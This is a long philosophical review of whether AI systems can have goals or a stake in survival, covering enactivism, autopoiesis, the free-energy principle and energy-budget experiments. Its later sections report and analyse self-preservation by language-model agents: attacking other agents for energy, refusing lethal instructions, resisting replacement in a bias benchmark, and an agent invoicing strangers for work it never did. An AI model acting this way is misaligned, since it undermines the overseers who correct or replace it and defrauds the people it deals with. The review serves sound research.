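Jaeger thinks the competence of AI systems has a limit that no amount of the present kind of engineering will remove. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, every possible problem has a defined starting point, a defined goal and a definite set of steps to search through. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it.

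According to Jaeger, an algorithm can't solve the problem of relevance, because it would face a regress. It can search for a solution only once the relevant features of the situation have been identified. Identifying them requires another search, with its own space of possibilities, and defining that space again requires identifying what is relevant. Yet even a bacterium can tell food from poison. Jaeger concludes that organisms solve the problem in some other way, and that it never arises for an algorithm, since nothing is relevant to something that isn't alive.

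The bacterium is a poor example because it doesn't work out what is relevant either. As Jaeger says, it has evolved mechanisms for telling nutrients from toxins, which means that the regress stopped because ancestors with worse mechanisms died. Training can stop it in a similar way, by leaving a network with sensitivities that nobody had to define. Jaeger could answer that people supply the target for training. They do, but this concerns whose standard the network meets, and the regress was supposed to show that a network could not cope with undefined problems at all.

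Ordinary software work provides some evidence that AI agents can find what is relevant in a situation nobody has defined for them. For example, an agent told only that a shop's checkout page is slow may trace the delay to one badly written database query, without being told which of ten thousand files is responsible or whether the fault is in the files at all. The METR exercises suggest that Jaeger's argument is stronger when applied to deciding which problems are worth working on, since designing a useful test depends largely on knowing what is worth testing. But doing a task worse than people is a difference of degree, and Jaeger's argument implies that algorithms can't do it at all.

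His argument from embodiment, by contrast, does not depend on performance. In a cell, enzymes read the DNA, and the DNA contains the instructions for making those enzymes, so the cell's "software" helps to build the "hardware" that reads it. A language model's computations do not make processors. This would remain true even if a model became a better programmer than any human, though whether some other program could produce itself is a separate question.

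### What greater competence leaves untouched

Engineers can give a system memory, initiative and the ability to catch mistakes, since these are all matters of performance. Better performance would not answer the objection that nothing is at stake for the system. Birhane and McGann make this objection to ChatGPT, which they say risks nothing when it generates text. They contrast it with people who use "algospeak", code words such as "unalive" for "dead" that get past automatic filters on social media. People invent these words because they badly want to keep talking about subjects like suicide and sex. A model can swap one word for another if asked, but Birhane and McGann doubt that it would ever do so because it needed the conversation to continue.

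They add that if models felt any such pressure, they would already be steering conversations toward what they wanted to discuss. This is not a good test, because a company could train a model to keep its users talking. The model would then change the subject, invent code words and ask leading questions, with no more at stake than before. If we can't infer a stake from that behaviour, we also can't infer the lack of one from its absence. Barandiaran and Almendros rely on better evidence, which is that a model's continued existence does not depend on what it says.

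In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) give a biologist's version of the objection and add a requirement that agents have a history. Organisms are precarious because they must find food and avoid being eaten. They are also historical, because every organism comes from an earlier one, whereas a flame can start without an earlier flame. Soto and Sonnenschein also think that organisms depend on the specific materials they are made of, so what an organism does can't be separated from its material the way a program can be separated from a computer. They conclude that cells are the simplest agents and that viruses aren't agents, because viruses act only through a host's machinery.

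Requiring agents to descend from earlier organisms would exclude flames without appealing to regulation, but it would exclude too much. If life had a beginning, the first cells had no such ancestors, and it would be strange to deny that they were agents while accepting that their otherwise identical offspring were. Viruses are a more useful comparison. Like a virus, a language model can spread in enormous numbers of copies while relying entirely on others for the machinery that runs and copies it, but it lacks the instructions a virus carries for making its own parts.

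Soto and Sonnenschein also ask who would judge whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator. An agent that runs tests and throws away its own bad work does judge its actions, but by a standard that isn't its own. If the user replaces the tests, the agent will work just as hard to pass the new ones, whereas nobody can change what a bacterium needs by giving it new instructions.

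### A threshold that does not require life

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose the most developed alternative among philosophers who take language models seriously. They look for a threshold for agency that humans and the higher animals pass and that does not presuppose life or consciousness. On their model, what an agent does always depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act), and its environment, and its actions change all three. It must also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack nuts with a stone to eat may then try to crack everything it finds. The starting goals can come from evolution or from a programmer, so being designed does not count against a machine.

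They compare this model with two systems from 2023. One was Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controlled each character. Every character began with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality, and stored what happened to it in a growing memory that it consulted before acting. The experimenters prompted a character named Isabella to hold a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. The characters built up a history this way, but they had no access to the real world. The other system, Coscientist, could search the web, read manuals, run code and operate laboratory equipment, and it carried out real chemical reactions, but it kept no memory from one experiment to the next.

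In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that combining the two designs could produce an agent, and that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper came out. The agent with a year of notes about a shop's website has an accessible history, and if it also writes new tools for itself, its repertoire is adaptive. It may decide to rebuild the search page after noticing that customers leave there. That looks like a new goal, so the agent probably meets their conditions.

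Their condition of authenticity, that an agent's actions not be the product of outside manipulation, is harder to apply. In Smallville, the guests meet it better than the hostess, Isabella, because each guest decided based on their own memories, whereas the experimenters wrote the idea of a party into hers. The website agent's owner could likewise add a new ambition to its notes, and the agent would later find it among its own. People can be influenced too, but others usually can't edit their memories directly. How well an agent meets the condition may therefore depend on how its owner treats it. That seems odd, but the agency of a person raised by a cult may depend on their treatment in a similar way.

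Barandiaran and Almendros could accept all these facts about the website agent, but they would still say it is not an agent, because it would lose nothing if the shop closed. The disagreement is about whether a goal becomes a system's own through the system's history or through what the system needs in order to exist. If people can have goals in which they have no stake, as the woman who left money for the marsh did, then a system's history is the better guide to whether a goal is its own. The agent's plan to rebuild the search page arose from a year of its own work, and neither its owner nor its developers had thought of it.

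## Whether an engineered metabolism would count

If a system can have goals only if it needs something in order to exist, the agent that looks after the shop's website has none, but an engineer might be able to supply what is missing. The theories of autonomy and precariousness suggest four tests for whether the engineer has succeeded:

- Does the system make its own parts?
- Does its activity keep its own processes going?
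- Is the danger it faces built into it, so that nobody can switch the danger off from outside and leave the system otherwise unchanged?
- Do its norms change when its organization does?

A bacterium passes all four. It builds its own enzymes, and it falls apart if its metabolism stops for long. Feeding it generously doesn't remove that danger, because it still has to turn the food into enzymes. Freezing it suspends the danger only by suspending its activity too. Its norms also change with its organization, without anyone having to supply the new ones. *E. coli* normally makes the amino acid histidine, but a mutant that lacks one of the necessary enzymes has to get histidine from its surroundings.

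The thermostat whose circuit board cracks at freezing point passes only the test about keeping itself going, and only on cold nights. If an engineer fits a tougher board, the thermostat will control the heating exactly as before, with the same set temperature.

Not every school would require every test. Autonomy theorists require a system to make its own parts, whereas the 2009 definition of agency requires only processes that sustain one another, and Levin requires neither. But all of them could usefully ask whether someone can remove the danger a program faces, because one line of code is enough to make a program "die".

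### Whether a simulated metabolism sustains anything

Suppose a programmer simulates a cell with enzymes, ion pumps and a membrane, and the cell breaks down when its food runs out. Critics say that nothing has sustained itself, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. The computer keeps running whether the simulated cell is thriving or dead. In *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, Veloz (2025) similarly argues that machine-learning systems pursue targets unconnected with any need to preserve themselves physically. On Veloz's view, a machine with goals of its own would need a physical medium that processed information and repaired itself in the same process.

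The opposing view is that a system's organization matters, whatever its medium. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, quotes Maturana and Varela's own statement that a machine's organization specifies relations among its components, not what the components are like. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* cites earlier work as having realized autopoietic entities in computational media. *Glamour muscles* (2023) goes further, arguing that a program that cannot move through space might be more embodied than a walking robot if it took part in continually negotiating its own design and integrity.

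A simulated cell might maintain itself even though a simulated storm can't get anyone wet. Wetting a person, like feeding an animal, involves something outside the computer, whereas self-maintenance is a relation among a system's own parts. We still need to know whether the simulated cell's parts really maintain one another or whether the programmer has simply declared that there is a cell.

In most simulations of cells, the programmer decides when the cell dies. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, point out that even "whole-cell" models assume from the start that a cell exists and then add a rule for its death. In one simulation of *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics, a cell died when a hole in its wall passed a critical size. If a programmer raised that threshold, the cell would survive with a bigger hole. McShaffrey and colleagues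 call such limits extrinsic. A real cell's limits are intrinsic, because they come from the processes that continually regenerate it. Simulating more molecules doesn't make a model's limits intrinsic, and a much simpler system can have intrinsic limits without simulating any.

### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. All others are off at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five "on" squares that changes shape and reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. It travels because squares ahead of it turn on and squares behind it turn off, so it keeps its form while changing what it is made of, rather as Jonas said an organism does.

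Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, use the glider to analyse precariousness. They distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and argue that each depends on which aspects of a system are hardwired into its definition and which emerge and need continual upkeep. In the Game of Life, the grid and the rule are hardwired, so nothing that happens in the game can damage them. The glider emerges from them and stops existing when its pattern breaks, even though the squares remain. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, argue that a system can be systemically precarious only if its identity emerges from a medium into which it can decay. The simulated *E. coli* does not meet this condition because its identity as a cell is hardwired.

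Beer and colleagues then worked out what a glider can survive. They treated each instance of a cell turning on, turning off or staying the same as a process, and linked two processes whenever the result of one helped to trigger the other. This gave them a network of 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two processes concern debris that the glider sheds, and the rest form a closed network. They used the network to recover the glider's sixteen possible configurations (two shapes, each with four orientations and a mirror image) and the surroundings in which each one survives.

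A glider and the two layers of squares around it occupy 78 squares, which allows 2⁷⁸ arrangements. About 144 quadrillion of these have a glider in the middle. The glider survives the next step in about 183 trillion of those, or one in 786, so most random surroundings destroy it at once.

No line of the program sets these limits. To make a glider tougher, a programmer would have to change the glider or the rule that governs the whole grid. The programmer could add a routine that redraws broken gliders, but they would still have broken, just as a heart that a doctor restarts has still stopped. The computer keeps running after a glider breaks, but a pond also remains after a bacterium in it dies. The analysis therefore refutes the claim that nothing in a computer can have limits of its own.

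It doesn't show that a glider has purposes. A glider responds to the squares next to it, but Beer and colleagues note that it cannot sense the next layer out, which helps determine whether it is about to be destroyed. It does nothing to avoid danger, so it lacks the adaptivity that Di Paolo requires. It also has no needs that it must act to meet. It would glide forever on an empty grid, whereas a bacterium in pure water starves.

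Even the glider's limits depend partly on the observer. Beer and colleagues count any disruption of its organization as its end, but they acknowledge that the boundary would shift if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as having survived. Biologists face similar choices about real cells. McShaffrey and colleagues describe a continuing debate about when a swelling, bursting cell has died.

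### Robots with something to lose

Engineers have mostly started with a working machine and added something for it to regulate, rather than building a machine that physically produces itself. According to Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, this is because self-producing machines have proved difficult to build.

Di Paolo had already tried something similar in 2000, using simulated robots with two wheels, two light sensors and a small neural network. When a neuron's activity left a set range, its incoming connections changed until the activity returned. Di Paolo used artificial evolution to select robots that both approached lights and kept their neurons within range, then swapped their left and right sensors. At first the robots steered away from the light. After a long period of rewiring, some approached it again, although no robot had faced swapped sensors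 during selection.

This result is striking because nobody programmed the recovery. The robot's habit of approaching lights had become tied to its network's internal stability, so restoring one tended to restore the other. But Di Paolo chose the range for the neurons' activity, and a robot whose neurons stayed outside it would have gone on running.

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making the danger physical by building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could register damage and regulate their own condition. They thought such machines might come to have something like feelings. Changing the software wouldn't make a soft skin hard to cut, so this danger is more than a number in a program. But it is closer to the fragility of a wine glass than to precariousness, because the robot's activity doesn't produce its skin, which would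 probably last longest if the robot were never used.

More recent proposals focus on energy. Karagöz (2025), in *Energentic Intelligence*, simulated an agent that could move, compute or stay idle on a grid where some places supplied more energy than others. At each step, the program added the energy the agent had harvested to its store and subtracted the cost of its action. Actions also produced heat, and the run ended if the energy ran out or the temperature rose too high. Karagöz compared three ways of behaving:

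- An agent that computed at a constant rate failed by the fifth step.
- An agent that only harvested energy survived but did no computing.
- An agent trained to balance harvesting, computing and cooling kept going and computed intermittently.

The comparison suggests that the third agent is not "choosing to live", as Karagöz describes it. If survival were the only goal, the agent that just harvested energy would have done nothing wrong. Karagöz objects that it abandons its purpose, so that purpose must include computing, and it came from Karagöz. Karagöz also supplied the reward that trained the third agent. If someone deleted the line that ends the run when the energy reaches zero, the program would keep running with a negative energy store.

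*AGI Needs Hunger*, a position paper presented in 2026, argues that today's AI systems are unmotivated because they lack the metabolic scarcity that all organisms face. It proposes "artificial hunger", an internal pressure to secure energy, as a requirement for real agency and consciousness. But hunger in an animal signals a need, and an engineer can install the signal without the need. Even a robot that depends on its battery differs from a starving animal, because when the battery goes flat, the robot stops but stays intact, and someone can recharge it a year later.

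Schwitzgebel's imaginary robot comes closer. It runs on solar power and moves toward light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. It detects faults in its own parts, orders replacements, rejects fakes and installs genuine ones. It can replace a defective processor while two others keep it running. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building it with ordinary engineering and thinks it would be minimally autopoietic.

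The obvious objection is that the robot doesn't make its parts. Schwitzgebel replies that people also depend on vitamins and amino acids that their bodies can't make, and sometimes order them online. But a person who eats amino acids still has to build proteins from them, while a robot that receives a processor only has to plug it in. Nearly all the work of making the processor is done by a factory that doesn't depend on the robot. This is a difference of degree, and Schwitzgebel narrows it by imagining a robot that assembles a leg from components or continually renews a shell that acid eats away.

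| System | Does it make its own parts? | Does its activity keep it going? | Is the danger built in? | Do its norms change with its organization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glider | Yes, within the grid | Yes | Yes | Its limits do, but it does not act on them |
| Di Paolo's rewiring robots | No, only new connection strengths | No, they run on regardless | No | No, the range is fixed |
| Man and Damasio's soft robots | No | Partly, by avoiding damage | Yes, but only as fragility | Partly, since a softer skin needs more care |
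| Karagöz's energy agent | No | Only by a rule of the simulation | No | No, unless someone edits the reward |
| A robot with artificial hunger | Not through hunger alone | Yes, if it really runs on what it collects | Not if running out only stops it | Not through hunger alone |
| Schwitzgebel's robot | Barely, by assembling them | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a heavier leg needs more light |

Most of these proposals penalise a machine for failing. The penalty may well make the machine behave more carefully, which could be all an engineer wants for a robot working far from a power supply. But it doesn't supply what the metabolism-first schools say is missing, which is a process that makes the very system that can fail, as a metabolism does.

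### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle describes staying alive in mathematical terms. It starts from the idea that a creature persists by remaining in the small range of states typical of its kind. A trout is nearly always in water, so being on dry land is improbable for it. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), where *p*(*o*) is its probability for that kind of creature. This is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly, because that means considering every possible cause of what the creature senses. Free energy is easier to calculate. It equals surprise plus *D*, which measures how far the creature's guess about those causes is from the best guess available. Since *D* is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. A creature can reduce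 free energy by improving its guess, or by acting so that its observations match what it expects, as the trout does when it flops back into the water. Choosing actions this way is called active inference. In many models, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction error.

One difficulty is that the description is too broad. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that it applies to two coupled pendulums, since they affect each other and a scientist can describe each as inferring the other's state. They call this "mere" active inference, because a pendulum cannot actively change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions based on the free energy expected in future states. Their example is a simulated bacterium that learned chemotaxis this way.

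Kiverstein and colleagues want to join the principle to the enactive view because they think each supplies what the other lacks. The enactive view explains why anything matters to a system, and the principle provides equations that could describe such a system precisely, including one whose habits sustain themselves. They discuss two main objections. One is that the mathematics assumes a system and its environment interact symmetrically, whereas an agent must be the source of an asymmetry. The other is that organisms have histories, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, but a system that always returns to the same steady pattern would keep no trace of how it got there. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) conclude in *Laying down a forking path* that the principle as it stands is in tension with enactive theory.

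Kiverstein and colleagues answer the objection about history by arguing that some systems keep approaching stable patterns without settling into any of them, and that such systems can learn in ways that depend on their past. They acknowledge that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built the formal models this would require. Their argument therefore gives a reason to try combining the two theories but doesn't yet show that the combination works.

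In *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), the philosopher Kathryn Nave raises a more basic objection, that the principle reduces autonomy to stability under disturbance, which pendulums and people share. It therefore can't distinguish a mechanism that holds a quantity steady from an agent that produces itself. Its supporters must either treat talk of goals as a useful fiction or attribute goals to pendulums. Nave prefers closure of constraints, and holds that a system has its own existence as a goal only if it must keep finding energy to rebuild the structures it consists of. Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) continues the argument. According to Radio and Podcast's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"*, the book argues that the chemical and energetic constraints of a metabolism are essential for understanding what organisms do.

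Being too general is a fault in a definition of life, but not necessarily in a modelling tool. Newton's laws apply to both stones and birds, and nobody considers that a flaw. So Kiverstein and colleagues can accept much of Nave's criticism, since they already use the enactive view to explain why things matter.

Nave does seem right, though, that minimizing prediction error doesn't amount to self-maintenance. An engineer could program a robot to expect to be inside a furnace. It would reduce its prediction error by driving in, and it would melt. This robot follows the same procedure as one that expects to stay cool, so the procedure alone can't be what makes a system maintain itself. That holds even if, as a defender could argue, the principle was only meant to describe systems that last.

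Nave also argues that no fixed set of equations can capture an organism, because organisms depend on replacing their matter and on changes in their abilities that nobody can state in advance. In *What Drives the Brain?*, Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025) similarly hold that disorganization lets living systems reorganize in unpredictable ways. If this is right, it is a serious objection to simulating an organism with fixed rules, but not to building one out of chemicals, since the engineer wouldn't have to write the equations first.

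### Building one out of chemicals

Suppose a laboratory assembled nonliving chemicals into a droplet that made its own enzymes and membrane, took in food and repaired itself. The droplet would pass all four tests, and the autonomy theorists would have little reason to deny that it had purposes of its own. Researchers have already built "xenobots", which Veloz describes as living robots, from frog cells, but the xenobots' metabolism is the one those cells already had.

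It is less clear what a metabolism would do for an AI system's other goals. Suppose engineers install a language-model agent in Schwitzgebel's robot, upgraded so that it really makes its own parts, and ask it to prepare a tax return. The robot needs light and raw materials, but the tax return is unrelated to those needs. On the weaker constitutive claim, a self-maintaining system can have any goal, so finishing the return could be the agent's own purpose. But the agent could have made the same plan on an ordinary server, where this claim implies it would have no purpose of its own. If the body doesn't affect how the agent forms or pursues the goal, it is hard to see how the body could make the goal the agent's own. A metabolism would make more difference if the agent had to weigh the client's deadline against its need for light.

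Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that machines that seek energy and reproduce are a more plausible and nearer threat than superintelligence, since invasive species such as zebra mussels do great harm without being intelligent. He proposes engineering standards that would stop AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, and energy audits to detect machines that have started to act for themselves. The worry is reasonable, because a machine that can get its own energy and copy itself is harder to shut down. But harvesting energy is a poor test for self-maintenance. The standards would ban an AI-controlled weather station with a solar panel, but not a program that earned money online and paid for its own server.

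## What language-model agents do when given an energy budget

Researchers have given language-model agents an energy budget, a stock of energy or money that an agent uses up by acting. The run ends when the budget is gone, so the agent is in roughly the position of a program that must earn money to pay for its own server. Many of these agents do things that keep them running. Their reasons are harder to explain, because none of them makes its own parts, and all of them learned from text written by mortal people, whose behavior they may be imitating.

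### Agents on a grid

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. Each agent was a language model that received a description of its surroundings at every step and replied with an action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1, and reaching a source added 50. The program removed any agent that ran out of energy. Agents could also share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

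The prompt set no objective and did not tell the agents to survive. The agents looked for energy anyway, and when it was plentiful, those running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced so readily that their population grew exponentially. But the prompt was hardly neutral. It warned that an agent without energy would die, gave each agent's age as "steps survived", listed its parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings" before every move. Masumori and Ikegami tested whether the phrase "attack and kill" caused the attacks and found similar behaviour with milder wording, but that test did not cover the warning about death.

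In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no source to replenish it. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials, although killing the other agent could gain it at most 20 units, enough to stand still for twenty more steps. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game, the rate fell to 16.7%.

The paper doesn't report the number of trials, but the figures fit six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and Claude Sonnet 4 shared energy in 16.7% of trials, with a mean of 0.333 shares and a standard deviation of 0.816, which matches two shares in one trial and none in the other five. GPT-4o therefore probably attacked in five of six trials under the ordinary prompt and one of six under the game prompt. If the extra sentence made no difference and the six attacks fell at random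 among the twelve trials, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop may show genuine survival instincts, since the model attacked less when it took the situation for a game. It could equally be a reason for doubt, because the model's behavior changed when only the description did. A starving bacterium swims toward sugar however its situation is described. The sentence given to the model was true, but it left the danger unchanged. The agent still lost energy at the same rate, and the program still removed it at the same point.

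In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami instructed agents to fetch a treasure from the north within 20 steps. The route was sometimes safe and sometimes crossed poison that, according to the prompt, would soon kill any agent that stepped on it.

| Model | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, game prompt | Obeyed, safe path | Obeyed, lethal path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 100% | 33.3% |
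| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83.3% |

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation overriding a task. But the models that always obeyed advanced only about 6.7 steps on the lethal path, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one, so they apparently died about halfway to the treasure. If crossing the poison could not bring back the treasure, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to cross. Near the edge of the poison, GPT-4o spent an average of 11 steps moving sideways or otherwise not going north, which could reflect reluctance to die or a search for a way around.

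The two tests also give conflicting results about which models have the supposed instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the scarcity trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused the poison but never attacked, and it gave energy away in 83.3% of the scarcity trials. A single drive to survive should have made a model protect itself in both situations, unless something else, such as training against harming others, suppressed the drive in one of them. A simpler explanation is that each model has learned different responses to different kinds of scene.

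### A price on every token

The grid agents used energy to move but not to reason. In *Metabolic Self-Organization*, Li (2026) made a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, spend energy on every token it generated, and measured this energy use with a proxy for the free energy in Friston's principle. Li also included the model's energy level in its input. This feedback lengthened the model's survival from about 20 steps to more than 31, and removing the feedback caused collapse within 13 steps.

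Li reports that a "functional self-boundary" emerged spontaneously. Judging by the measurements, this is a feedback loop in which a number describing the model's energy enters its input and changes its output in a way that makes the energy last longer. A car that switches to an economy setting when its tank is low has the same kind of loop. Li may call the model's loop a boundary because it treats the model's own budget differently from everything else. But Li's program defined and tracked that budget, whereas a cell's metabolism makes the membrane that separates the cell from the water around it.

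Li also found that, with feedback, the free-energy measure hardly varied with the amount of energy left (a slope of 0.0004, compared with 0.0043 without feedback). Li describes this as constant frugality, which makes the loop look less like a living thing's response to danger. It is a good way to save energy, but it isn't adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. A model that uses little energy whether its store is full or nearly empty is more like the cell with a thick wall.

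Li also found that the timing of disturbances mattered more than their size. Survival averaged 20.5 steps under noise that drifted gradually and 8.6 under noise that varied independently from step to step. This helps show how stable the loop is, whether or not anything is at stake for the model.

Agents also economize when nobody mentions survival. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents that build simulation models under a cap on the tokens they can produce. When the researchers added a notice about the budget, runs that stopped at the cap fell from 10 of 24 to 2 of 16, and energy per solved task fell by about 40%. An agent that reached the cap lost its chance to finish the work, which was apparently enough to make the notice useful. So Li's longer runs don't have to mean that the model was protecting itself.

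### Six agents with real money

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) used real money as the energy budget instead of a simulated resource. For about twelve weeks, they ran six agents with persistent memory, internet access and no assigned task. Each call to a language model cost money, and the researchers treated an exhausted budget as death.

The models kept no memory between sessions. Each time an agent woke, the software loaded files in which the agent had described who it was and how it should act. The agent could revise these files for its next session. One agent at first woke every five minutes, so it used much of its daily budget overnight waking up and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent rewrote its self-description around a message wishing its next self good morning.

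This is the closest thing to self-production in the three studies, because the agent's activity makes some of what its later activity depends on. Masumori and colleagues call it a limited loop of self-reconstruction and say they are not claiming closure or autopoiesis. They are right to limit the claim, because although the agents wrote the files, people supplied the money, created accounts, repaired failures and installed many of the changes the agents asked for.

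No agent earned enough to keep itself running before its initial $600 ran out, so from 9 May the researchers gave each one a basic income of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger paid $5, a third of a day's income, for a book of essays by the agent called sami. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

Agents told directly to make money have also done badly, so these agents' failure to earn doesn't show that they were indifferent to survival. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving seven leading models $300 and a computer each. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, and almost all chose to sleep most of the time. Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) reports a later test by the research group Andon Labs, where three newer models ran five businesses each.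 All fifteen lost money, and the model with the smallest average loss sold nothing. Some of the difficulty may also come from outside the agents. Masumori and colleagues point out that phone checks and tests for human users shut agents out of many services.

The clearest change during the OpenLife run was in unprompted activity. Masumori and colleagues sorted about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first the agents almost always reacted to somebody, but later most of their messages were spontaneous.

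The steep part of that rise followed a change to the system prompt in late April. The software underneath OpenLife came with instructions that the agent was a personal assistant, had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. It also made the agents stay silent when idle. The researchers removed all this and described the agent as artificial life, living in the real world. Agents that no longer have to stay silent when idle will send more messages that aren't replies to anyone. A timer also repeatedly started the agents' sessions, and messages sent in those sessions could still count as spontaneous. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate emergence from the effect of the new description.

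Before April, sami had already written about its survival. In an early post on the website DEV Community, it gave the terms of its existence as "Thirty days. After that, earn your own living or die." In the same post, it wrote that its creator had asked whether it wanted a name of its own. Masumori and colleagues also say they did not hide the nature of the experiment from the agents, who sometimes discussed it.

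The agents did become more different from one another, which is harder to attribute to the prompt alone. Masumori and colleagues measured how much more each agent's writings resembled one another than they resembled the other agents' writings. In self-directed work, this distinctness rose from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, while in conversation the agents stayed much alike. They ran on four different language models, but that was true from the start, so it doesn't explain the rise. Their memories and projects probably contributed. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another animated models of artificial life. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, who look for the source of an individual's goals in its history, would find this more interesting than anything the agents did about money.

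### Survival behaviour without self-maintenance

Self-preserving behaviour and self-maintenance can each occur without the other. A glider in the Game of Life keeps itself going but does nothing to avoid danger. A grid agent tries to avoid running out of energy, but its activity doesn't build or repair anything it runs on. When the program removes a GPT-4o agent from the grid, it deletes only a record of the agent's status and its memory of the last three steps, leaving the model's weights and the computers that run them unaffected.

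OpenLife's budget was real money, but the researchers could still remove the danger the agents faced, and on 9 May they mostly did. The agents kept writing, talking and making things, though they sent fewer messages under the new limit. Unlike the danger that comes with a metabolism, theirs was therefore not built in.

Survival behaviour alone cannot prove that an agent has a stake in surviving. *The Embodied Hijack* similarly distinguishes systems that produce signals of agency from systems whose organization grounds those signals. It puts language models at the same level as thermostats, with no stake in their own persistence. We can learn little from that comparison about what language models can do, but it is a fair description of what the grid agents would lose by running out of energy.

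Models will also favor an AI system whose role they have just been assigned. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

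The model and the performance figures were the same in both roles. If the model were protecting something it depended on, changing the prompt should not have changed which side it protected. Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge as neutral outsiders. The verdicts given in the replacement's role mostly agreed with the neutral ones, so most of the bias came from the existing system's resistance to replacement. Models therefore don't argue equally hard for every role, possibly because they have learned how people argue when they are about to lose their jobs.

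A low rate isn't proof of good judgment either. In a test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with lower scores. It may have learned to defer to any challenger, which would be consistent but not rational.

### Text, goals or the start of a norm

Masumori and Ikegami think models learn survival behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) gives the same explanation for models' talk about wanting to continue. It reports that longer prompts increased such talk in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained how the model could describe itself reduced it in most of them.

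The best causal evidence comes from changing the training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the material about AI in their training data. Each test question offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, acquiring resources or deceiving somebody. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. This fell to 31% when most discussion of AI was filtered out, and to 9% when the researchers added to the ordinary text documents about AI systems behaving well.

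This shows that what a model reads can change how often it chooses such actions. It doesn't measure the effect on survival alone, because the questions covered several kinds of misbehaviour. It also doesn't explain the 31%, which may come from the human writing about staying alive that was still in the filtered text, but the misaligned options were also useful for many goals.

The second explanation is that an agent usually can't finish anything once it has stopped running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running. This is why the relief planner moved its data out of the flood's path. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that self-preserving behaviour can appear this way as a side effect of competent goal pursuit, without anyone designing it.

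In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence that agents' behaviour around a survival limit depends on their goal. They put five small language models in a shared economy for 30 rounds. Producing *T* tokens with a model of size *S* used 0.015 × *T* × √*S* units of energy, so 2,000 tokens used 60 units for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9. Agents earned energy by answering exam questions correctly. An agent that reached zero energy was inactive until another agent donated energy to revive it.

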